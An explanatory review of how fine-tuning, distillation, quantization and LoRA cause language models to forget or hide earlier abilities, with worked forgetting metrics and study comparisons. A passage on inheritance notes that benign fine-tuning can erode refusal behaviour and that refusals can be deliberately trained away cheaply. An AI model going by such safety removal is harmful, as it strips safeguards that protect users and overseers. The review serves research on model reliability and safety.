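# Capability loss and forgetting in fine-tuned, distilled and compressed language models

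## What does a derived model inherit, and how is a loss counted?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as "the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs". A model usually has billions of these numbers, and training sets their values. Developers usually start from an existing model, the parent, and make a cheaper, smaller or more specialised model from it, called a derivative. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, passed three million models by 2026. According to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), most of them descend from a few originals.

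These families can span several generations. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced one that begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models across five generations. IBM's model had eighteen direct children, and only two of those had children of their own. A model in the last generation is several modifications away from what IBM released.

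### How a parent becomes a derivative

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example answers. For each example, the training algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that makes the example answer more probable. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

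All three procedures keep the parent's structure and change only the values of its weights, but the size of the change varies widely. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* using the task vector, which is the derivative's weights minus the parent's. For s1.1, a reasoning model fine-tuned on a small dataset, the task vector was 0.6% as long as the parent's weight vector. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which went through large-scale further training on code, it was 87% as long.

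Quantization and pruning do not teach the model anything new. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can encode 65,536 different values but four bits can encode only 16, so converting from 16-bit to 4-bit storage rounds every weight coarsely. Pruning removes individual weights or whole layers. Both aim to produce a model that behaves the same but takes fewer resources to run, so any change in its answers is a defect, even one that raises its score.

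Merging combines the weights of several models into one model without further training. In the simplest case, two models share an ancestor, and each weight of the merged model is a weighted average of their corresponding weights.

Unlike fine-tuning and compression, distillation need not copy any weights. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model, either from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The student usually starts with weights from earlier training, so it inherits from both its starting model and its teacher. For example, two of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, started as Qwen2.5-Math models and learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested these two and twelve models that other groups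 later trained from them, and detected the teacher's signature in the responses of all fourteen.

Developers also chain these steps. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Meta made the two smaller Llama-3.2 models by pruning Llama-3.1 and then distilling from a larger model.

### The claim about inheritance

A trait of a model is heritable, as the word is used here, to the extent that its derivatives keep it, and some traits can be more heritable than others. (Biologists use the word more narrowly, for the share of the variation in a population that genetic differences account for.) *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) lists what a fine-tuned model takes over from its parent: knowledge, the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, cultural associations, memorized data and the licence. Câmara runs a company that builds an alternative to such models, and declares this conflict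 of interest. Derivatives do not always keep the parent's licence, however. Laufer and colleagues found that the licences developers declare for derivatives drift from restrictive towards permissive ones, at times against the parent's terms.

Resemblance alone does not prove inheritance either. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* tested whether shared ancestry explained a common pattern in how small language models internally represent true and false statements. Two models that were never distilled, OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B, fitted the pattern better than both distilled Llama models. A trait that unrelated models also have may result from the kind of training they share.

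A derived model is commonly said to inherit its parent's abilities but not its safety behaviour, or to inherit much less of it. Safety behaviour means how a model responds to risky requests by default, and researchers most often measure it as refusal. For fine-tuning, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) opens with a version of this claim, that training a model on maths problems breaks its safety guardrails. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that this erosion is a structural property of fine-tuning, since it happens even with harmless data. For distillation, *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) proposes that a student acquires its teacher's competence more easily than the stability that constrained the teacher.

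The claim that safety is less heritable than ability matters for policy because developers run their safety tests on one particular set of weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a model which passed may have derivatives that would fail, and that nobody can check them before people use them. Part of its evidence concerns deliberate removal, where someone spends a few hundred dollars on training away the refusals. Only safety loss that occurs as a side effect of benign fine-tuning, on ordinary data with no harmful content, bears on the claim, because someone could presumably destroy a model's arithmetic on purpose too.

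There is also direct evidence that students can inherit safety behaviour from their teacher. *Imprinting* (2026) distilled students from different versions of one teacher, Qwen3-32B, including one that tended to avoid harm and one that tended to accept it. The students improved on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and also took on the disposition of the version that taught them. This happened with all three student models, though the effect was less consistent with another family of teachers. The claim that safety never survives in a derived model is therefore false. To compare how much safety and capability survive, researchers have to measure both in the same derivatives and in a comparable way.

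### What a model can do and what it does by default

Capability and safety behaviour are hard to measure comparably because a capability is what a model can do when prompted well, while safety behaviour is what it does when prompted without special care. A model may refuse to explain how to pick a lock even though it could do so perfectly, or it may agree and get the explanation wrong.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, base their evaluation on this distinction, sorting tests under CAN (what a model can do under ideal prompting), WILL (what it does by default) and HOW (how reliably it follows instructions and formats). Knowledge and reasoning fall under CAN, while refusal of unsafe requests falls under WILL, along with habits such as wordiness and hedging. Researchers differ on where truthfulness belongs. Thede and colleagues put TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat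 popular misconceptions, under CAN, whereas Harmon and colleagues treat truthfulness, like safety, as a default that a helpful prompt would distort.

In practice, ability tests and safety tests differ in whether the prompt can include examples. To test whether a model can do algebra, a tester may include several solved problems to show the format. A test of whether it refuses dangerous requests can't include several refusals, because the examples would produce the behaviour being tested. Harmon and colleagues therefore ran safety tests only when both the parent and the derivative were instruction-tuned models, which need no examples. As a result, ability scores tend to be measured with examples in the prompt and safety scores without them, and the two use different scales.

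Help matters because a model can fail a question either because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability and doesn't show it. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. When Harmon and colleagues asked a model trained heavily on code a plain factual question, it might wrap the answer in a program, where the automatic grader could not find it. Such models appeared to have forgotten a great deal when given chat-style prompts, but much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes the general point that one can't tell from accuracy at a single moment in training whether knowledge is gone or only hidden.

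### Why averages mislead

The usual way to check a derived model is to run it and its parent on the same benchmark and compare their scores. This can miss a loss in two ways.

A benchmark may test the wrong ability. When Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. Its score on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.4% and its score for following instructions by 0.7%, so anyone who checked only those two scores would have missed the loss.

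Gains and losses can nearly cancel out within a single benchmark. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models with their quantized versions on seven tests. Average accuracy changed by at most two points, but under five of the six quantization schemes a substantial share of answers, up to 13.6%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

After compression, about as many answers can change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even though a wrong answer on a four-option question can also change to either of two other wrong options. Dutta and colleagues looked at the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. A small disturbance can change the answer when this gap is narrow, and the gaps are narrower where the model is wrong. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right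 answers on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and 13.2% of the wrong ones. The wrong answers that changed also landed on the right option somewhat more than a third of the time.

Flip rates are not always comparable across papers because definitions differ. Dutta and colleagues and *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. *HiFA4* (2026) includes them, which gives a higher rate for the same model. *HiFA4* also gives more weight to changes from right to wrong, on the grounds that new right answers are often due to noise while new wrong ones show a lost ability. The claim about new wrong answers is doubtful, because some right answers also have narrow gaps and noise can overturn those just as easily.

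### Counting question by question

Harmon and colleagues keep the two flows apart. They give the parent and the derivative the same $N$ questions and record for each question whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0). Forgetting $F$ is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer $BT$ is the share that go from wrong to right:

$$F = \frac{\text{number of } 1 \to 0}{N}, \qquad BT = \frac{\text{number of } 0 \to 1}{N}$$

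The change in accuracy is $BT - F$, which is all that an average can show. Take 1,000 questions with four options each, on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Forgetting is 15% and backward transfer 5%, behind a net fall of 10 points.

Some of these changes are luck. A model that guesses at a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and if it guesses again later it may well be wrong. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Wrong answers then reveal how many lucky ones there must have been. With accuracy $a$, the share of lucky answers is

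$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

In the example, the parent answered 20% of the questions wrong, so it guessed another 6.7% correctly and knew the remaining 73.3%. The derivative answered 30% wrong, guessed 10% correctly and knew 60%.

A lucky answer before and a wrong answer after looks like forgetting. The expected share of such cases is the lucky share before times the error rate after:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}) = \frac{0.2}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.02$$

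For backward transfer the calculation runs the other way, with the error rate before times the lucky share after:

$$BT_{\text{chance}} = (1-a_{\text{pre}})\,\frac{1-a_{\text{post}}}{k-1} = 0.2 \times \frac{0.3}{3} = 0.02$$

The two expressions are always equal, so the correction reduces both flows by the same amount. Subtracting it and setting any negative result to zero leaves 13% forgetting and 3% backward transfer. The net fall is still 10 points. The parent could answer 73.3% of the questions without guessing, which is the most that could be forgotten. The derived model lost a little under a fifth of that.

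Harmon and colleagues illustrate their method with the same two accuracies but get a different result. They start from a raw forgetting of 10%, which would mean that no question went from wrong to right, and report "about 6%" after correction, although their own formula gives 8%.

The correction assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options. Dutta and colleagues' results count against this, since the wrong answers that changed did not spread evenly over the remaining options. The correction also assumes that guesses before and after the change are independent. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which tested small models with the answer options in different orders, notes that a model often repeats the same wrong option. If a derivative repeats its parent's guesses in the same way, luck causes fewer changes than the formula predicts, and the correction subtracts too much.

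The formula also uses a simplification that errs in the opposite direction. It assumes that a lucky answer has the same 30% chance of later turning wrong as any other answer, but a model that is still guessing will be wrong 75% of the time. Suppose the derivative in the example lost 133 of the 733 answers that its parent knew, learned nothing, and made a fresh guess at every question it did not know. Of the 133 lost answers, 100 would turn wrong. Of the parent's 67 lucky answers, 50 would turn wrong, and of its 200 wrong answers, 50 would turn right. In total, 150 answers would turn wrong and 50 would turn right, which matches the table. The 3% of backward transfer that remains after the correction could therefore also be luck.

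Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against a stricter one. They ran every test at least three times with different random seeds and counted only the questions on which pairs of runs agreed, both before and after training. The two measures were closely correlated across the benchmarks. The stricter measure filters out answers that vary from run to run, but it would still count a lucky guess as knowledge if the model repeated it every time.

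## How much do fine-tuned models forget?

A small neural network that learns one task and then another can forget the first almost completely. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called this catastrophic interference in 1989, and it is easy to reproduce in a small language model. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1000. Training on each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones.

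Early studies of large language models reported losses nearly as bad. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned chat models on eight datasets. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model solved 28.8% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K before this training and 2% afterwards.

Developers nevertheless train their models in many successive stages, and the models keep improving. Harmon and colleagues therefore measured forgetting in released models.

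### Forgetting at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues compared about 30 derivatives with their parents on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, which are divided into almost a hundred subjects. Some parents were base models, trained only to continue text. Others had already had instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that trains a model to answer requests. The figures are shares of all questions, corrected for chance.

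| Training stage | Derivatives | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training on code or maths | 5 | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

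The gains are largest in mathematics and logic. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, 35.0% of the maths questions and 28.9% of the logic questions went from wrong to right. Only 3.3% and 4.8% went from right to wrong. Instruction tuning also brought gains of 14% to 22% in maths. Harmon and colleagues think that much of the improvement comes from better elicitation rather than new knowledge, since base models are hard to prompt.

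The losses are largest on two groups of questions, which Harmon and colleagues call culture and knowledge. The same Llama derivative forgot 29.0% of the culture questions. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 forgot 25.3% of the culture and 20.6% of the knowledge questions, but only 5.9% of the science and technology questions.

These labels are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" combines two of MMLU's many subjects with a reading comprehension test and a task about counting objects. Most MMLU questions about history, law, medicine or physics fall under liberal arts or science, where the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models forgot between 4.4% and 8.7%. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests that had similar trends in forgetting, so some group was likely to stand out. Their results show severe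 forgetting on a few tasks but are weak evidence that cultural knowledge in general is fragile.

Training for reasoning on large datasets gave the most varied results. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, forgot 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training hardly changed it. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter maths model, forgot 28.8%. Its parent model had answered only 54.5% of the questions correctly, so OpenMath2 got more than half of those wrong. Broader training data seems to reduce forgetting. OpenThinker2, which was trained on a mix of domains, forgot 2.9%, while two models trained narrowly on code reasoning forgot 14.9% and 17.7%.

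But some of the highest figures overstate the loss. Besides the code models that wrapped their answers in programs, Harmon and colleagues found models that gave a number when the prompt asked for a letter. The maths model that forgot 21.4% after reasoning training often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. These are real defects, but they do not prove that the models lost the knowledge.

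### A wider set of tests

Thede and colleagues fine-tuned their own models for CapTrack. They started from seven instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion parameters and trained each for one pass over a legal or medical dataset. The supervised fine-tuning dataset had 60,000 examples, half of them general, and the preference optimization dataset had 126,000. They then compared the fine-tuned models with the originals on 28 benchmarks, which include conversations, tool use, long documents and questions in other languages. They report relative changes, so a score that falls from 50 to 45 counts as −10%.

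Supervised fine-tuning did far more damage than preference optimization. To rule out the data as the reason, Thede and colleagues compared the two using the same number of examples, share of domain data, learning rate and batch size. The average change was −12.66% for supervised fine-tuning and about −2.7% for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO compares the model throughout training with a frozen copy of its parent, and they think this limits how far the model drifts. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, was closer to DPO, at around −4% on three mid-sized models.

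Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning also recovered some of the lost capability. In the Llama models, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score may reflect superficial compensation, such as padding or rigid answer patterns.

The average change of −12.66% combines lost abilities with changes in default behaviour. Default behaviours, including refusals, drifted most. Supervised fine-tuning on the legal data cut verbosity by 39.3% in the Gemma models and 35.8% in the Llama models, though some users would welcome shorter answers. Losses in knowledge and basic skills were smaller, at 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, and came mainly from maths and code. The Qwen models stayed stable in these areas. The Llama models got 16.6% worse at keeping track of a conversation over several turns, while the use of long documents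 hardly changed in any model family.

The largest losses were in multilingual ability. On maths and reading questions in other languages, the Llama models lost up to 29.4% after supervised fine-tuning and about 9% after preference optimization, while Gemma was largely unaffected. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data lost 16.4% on multilingual tasks while its MMLU-Pro score held steady, and it showed no visible gain in law. Its score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, moved by less than 1% under all three training recipes that Thede and colleagues tried, though a public benchmark may miss part of what the model learned from the legal data.

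The forgetting does not seem to be due to the data being specialised. Thede and colleagues repeated the training with an equally large sample from Tulu 3, a general collection of instructions and preferences. Some abilities then declined less and others more, and neither kind of data was consistently better.

### Why one study finds mild forgetting and the other severe

Harmon and colleagues describe most of the forgetting they found as low to moderate, while CapTrack reports some losses of 20% or more, which it classes as catastrophic. This gap is not explained by the fact that Harmon and colleagues count each forgotten question while CapTrack measures only the net change. When Qwen2.5-7B was instruction-tuned, it forgot 8.2% of Harmon and colleagues' questions and gained 11.0%, which CapTrack would have recorded as an improvement. Harmon and colleagues' method therefore usually finds more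 forgetting on the same answers. CapTrack's use of relative changes has the opposite effect, since a loss of a few points looks large when the parent's score was low.

Differences in how the studies extracted answers do not explain the gap either. Harmon and colleagues required a last line of the exact form "Answer: B". Thede and colleagues passed badly formatted multiple-choice answers to a second language model, which checked them against the right answer. The stricter rule should produce more apparent forgetting, yet Harmon and colleagues, who used it, judged forgetting to be milder. The rule matters more for the outliers within their study.

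The parent models differed, which could matter. Most of Harmon and colleagues' parents were base models, which have a lot to gain from learning to follow instructions and few conversational habits to lose. All of Thede and colleagues' parents had already been trained to follow instructions, and further training could disturb that ability. But the five models that Harmon and colleagues tested after light reasoning training forgot the least, and their parents were also instruction-tuned.

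The remaining explanations, the training recipe and the choice of tests, seem more plausible. Thede and colleagues used one recipe for all models and deliberately did not tune it for each. Companies that release a model have usually tried several versions and presumably discarded the broken ones.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with many different settings and tested nine kinds of earlier ability and safety behaviour. Most of the drop came on tests where the model writes out its answer, such as code, maths and instruction following. Scores on four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, stayed comparatively stable. Harmon and colleagues' tests fall between these two types because their models reason in writing before picking an option. Their tests don't cover conversations, tool calls or other languages.

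### How much depends on the training settings

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples each step averages over. Joshi and colleagues found that these settings can determine whether fine-tuning causes severe forgetting or almost none. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the best run, but 9.27 points higher on the model's earlier abilities.

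Developers who choose settings by looking only at the new task can therefore lose a lot of existing ability for a small gain. On a chemistry task, the settings with the best new score gained 2.2 points over a more careful choice but lost 7.1 more points elsewhere. Settings also mattered when the model learned chemistry first and tool use second. It forgot much of its chemistry with aggressive settings in the second stage, but kept nearly all of it with gentler ones. Large losses in early studies of sequential training may thus partly reflect their settings. Joshi and colleagues note that several of those studies used a single fixed recipe.

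Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities much better at similar performance on the new task. They argue that a model trained on its own answers tends towards the solution closest to its current behaviour, while training on answers from elsewhere can move it arbitrarily far away. Joshi and colleagues reran a comparison of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B and found that, with better settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

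Their own results still show some advantage to training a model on its own answers. They tested self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model writes an answer and a copy of it that has seen the example answer corrects it word by word. This method worked across a wider range of learning rates than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On questions from the American bar exam, it gained 18.5 points when the average loss elsewhere was limited to three points, compared with 7.3 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On the other two tasks, the methods performed about equally.

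The matched test in CapTrack may not compare supervised fine-tuning and DPO fairly, because a learning rate that suits one method may not suit the other. But DPO also forgot less in the main experiments, where Thede and colleagues chose separate rates that gave comparable results in the target domain. At least in the legal domain, DPO did not forget less simply because it learned less, since it raised the LegalBench score more than supervised fine-tuning did in five of the seven models.

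Training with a low learning rate takes more computing time. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps a model needed to reach the same level on the new data. They avoided this by having the parent generate text without any prompt and training the derivative to keep its predictions on that text close to the parent's. When they taught the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to write code for hardware design, this method almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of science and general knowledge.

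A similar approach worked less well for Thede and colleagues. Half of their supervised examples were general ones, meant to preserve old abilities, but leaving these out made some abilities worse and others better. Marek and colleagues' results suggest this may be because general data from elsewhere doesn't help a model retain its old abilities. When they mixed in another model's training text and used ordinary next-word training on it, forgetting increased, perhaps because the model then had a second new body of text to learn.

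### Do larger models forget less?

Harmon and colleagues conclude that forgetting falls slightly as models get larger, except after reasoning training with a lot of data, where they found no clear pattern. Their tables support a somewhat stronger conclusion, because a larger model answers more questions correctly to begin with and so can forget more. The figures in brackets are the share of questions forgotten divided by the share the parent model answered correctly.

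| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code training of Qwen2.5 | 6.8% (13%) | 7.6% (13%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.4% (9%) |
| Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 | 8.5% (17%) | 8.2% (14%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.7% (9%) |
| Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-Coder | 13.0% (27%) | 10.9% (19%) | 8.9% (13%) | 8.4% (12%) |
| Light reasoning training (s1.1) | – | 7.7% (12%) | 5.3% (7%) | 3.9% (5%) |

After code training, the raw figures show no trend with model size, but the fraction of its knowledge that a model lost falls from 13% to 9% as size increases. Some of this difference may be noise, because Harmon and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness. Small models probably assign lower probability to their answers, so more of those answers would change between runs even without forgetting.

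Other studies disagree on whether larger models forget less. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion, and that more fine-tuning data made forgetting worse. An earlier study by Luo and colleagues, which Harmon and colleagues cite, found that larger models forgot more in the range from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size between 4 and 80 billion parameters, except that smaller models got worse at citing sources. The lack of a consistent effect is surprising because relative scores should make strong models look more stable. But they tested only two or three sizes per model family, and the differences between families were large.

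An explanation from Marek and colleagues could account for some of the disagreement. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, and a model that is nearly full has to overwrite something to learn. How full it is depends on its size and how much text it has seen. The researchers trained models on English text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. Models with longer English training forgot more than others of the same size, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones that were equally good at English.

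Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, far more than the 7 to 20 that make the best use of computing power in training. Such models may have little spare capacity, but the direct evidence comes from very small models, many with only six million parameters. Spare capacity also doesn't guarantee that a model won't forget. Joshi and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model forgot severely under bad settings.

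### Does low-rank adaptation protect old abilities?

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the parent's weights and learns only a restricted correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

$$W' = W + \gamma AB$$

where $A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank $r$ is small. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 16$, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. LoRA saves memory, and it seems plausible that a model which can change less will also forget less.

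*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. It measures forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, a LoRA model of rank 64 scored 50.9% on these tests and the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4%. The LoRA model also learned less, solving 41.7% of new programming problems compared with 49.7% for the fully fine-tuned model. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less.

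The maths results in "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" were different. A LoRA model of rank 256 and the fully fine-tuned model ended with almost the same score on the three tests (56.7% and 55.9%), and full fine-tuning offered the better balance between learning and forgetting. The paper's title, which became a rule of thumb, describes its programming results better than its maths results.

Several later studies agree that LoRA tends to forget less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that it forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, though LoRA forgot more at high learning rates. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few weights, and LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. LoRA still causes some forgetting, and *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025)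 adds a penalty on changes to important weights to reduce it.

Less forgetting does not always mean a better model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a series of tasks. Forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and only 0.6% with LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned model finished with a higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%. Thede and colleagues found a similar trade-off within LoRA, where higher ranks and learning rates increased both legal skill and forgetting.

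The strongest challenge to LoRA's reputation again concerns the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues tried many rates for each method but compared forgetting only at the rate that was best for learning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reproduced their result that way. But when they compared the methods across all rates, they found that for every LoRA model, some fully fine-tuned model had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This held when full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as the parent model's original training (the optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight changes). With a different optimizer, full fine-tuning forgot more.

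Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning in a model with 205 million parameters. They used the same low learning rate for both methods, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage, since Biderman and colleagues found LoRA very sensitive to such settings.

The question is still open for larger models trained on code. Liu and colleagues used maths data in their experiment with Llama-2-7B, and Biderman and colleagues had also preferred full fine-tuning for maths. For programming, where LoRA had shown its clearest advantage, Liu and colleagues tested only the much smaller GPT-2.

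## Does fine-tuning erase an ability or make it harder to reach?

When a fine-tuned model gets a question wrong that the original model got right, the knowledge may be erased or only hidden. A better prompt or a little more training can bring back a hidden ability, but the model has to relearn an erased one.

### How a training step disturbs old abilities

A language model's abilities share weights. Weights that help it write code also help it answer history questions, so a change that improves its code can also change its history answers. Fine-tuning measures the model's error, or loss, only on the new examples. Worse history answers don't raise this loss, so the training doesn't correct them.

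Marek and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that learned to fit points on the left of a graph and then points on the right. During the second round of training, its predictions on the left drifted away from the old points. When they added a penalty for changing those predictions, the network fitted both sides.

The damage from one step depends on its length and direction. Let $\theta$ be the weights and $\eta$ the learning rate, and let $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradients, the directions in which the new and the old loss rise fastest. A training step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_{\text{new}}$. For a small step, the old loss is then roughly

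$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^\top H_{\text{old}}\, g_{\text{new}}$$

where $H_{\text{old}}$ describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. If the two gradients point the same way, the middle term lowers the old loss, and if they point in opposite ways it raises it. A parent that trained for a long time on the old data sits near a low point of the old loss, where $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero. The last term then dominates. Almost any step makes the old loss worse, and a step twice as long does four times the damage, but a step in a flat direction does very little.

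In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which weights change. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five tasks in turn. After the last task, its average accuracy across all five was 55.9%. Penalising changes to the weights that had changed most during earlier tasks raised this to 67.3%, while penalising changes to the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%. The form of the penalty mattered about as much, since a squared penalty on the weights that had changed most gave only 57.4%.

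### Lost knowledge or lost access?

Suhas Kotha and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2024. As Harmon and colleagues summarise it, fine-tuning leaves the ability in place but skews the model's implicit inference about which task it has been given. This would fit the behaviour of the code models that answered factual questions with a program. Training on TRACE, a sequence of eight datasets, nearly wiped out Llama 2's maths score. Another study that Harmon and colleagues list attributes the losses on TRACE mainly to weaker instruction following.

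In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with invented facts, so they knew exactly what the model had learned and when. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

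To test whether the model had lost the old facts, the researchers retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining could not have taught it the facts in the second half. Even after all the training on new people, the model answered 96% of the second half correctly. However, an ordinary user could not easily recover these facts, because the retraining was a full pass over half of the old questions.

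Zheng and colleagues also reran TRACE with Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on a task sometimes dropped to zero and then recovered while the model trained on other tasks, which would be hard to explain if the ability had been erased.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* proposes a mechanism for how facts can disappear and return. The researchers trained a small network on two groups of invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, in half and used one half for each group. Then they fine-tuned the network on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the network had learned the new ones, partly recovered as it learned them, and later declined slowly. The network never saw group A again, so the facts that came back must have survived the collapse. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of A's facts declined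 slowly without first collapsing.

A simplified model explains the three phases. It looks up each fact $i$ with an internal pattern, or key:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All facts share the part $\mu$ because their questions resemble each other, while $e_i$ is specific to one fact. A training step on a new fact shifts the model's internal state for an old fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is about $\alpha$. Early in fine-tuning, every new example pushes the model towards B's half of the answers, and because of the shared part, this push affects all the old facts too. The model then ranks B's answers above A's on the old facts, although for most of them it still ranks the right answer first within A's half.

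The push later reverses because of normalization, a step in the network that keeps the overall size of the internal state fixed. As the shared shift grows, it leaves less room for the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. The model needs that part to get the new facts right, so training undoes the shift, and A's facts become readable again. Small changes to individual facts accumulate throughout and cause the slow, lasting decline.

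Real language models do not always recover old knowledge by themselves. When the researchers taught OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, random facts about invented people, its recall of older facts collapsed and then recovered. Its recall never recovered when they taught it the manufacturers of real products, probably because a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful. Most of the old facts were still in the model, however. Removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored them, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

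Both accounts of forgetting are therefore partly right, at least for short factual answers. Fine-tuning quickly makes many facts harder to reach at once, and more slowly erases them one by one. A steady decline in accuracy does not prove erasure, since the decline after the product training was mostly loss of access.

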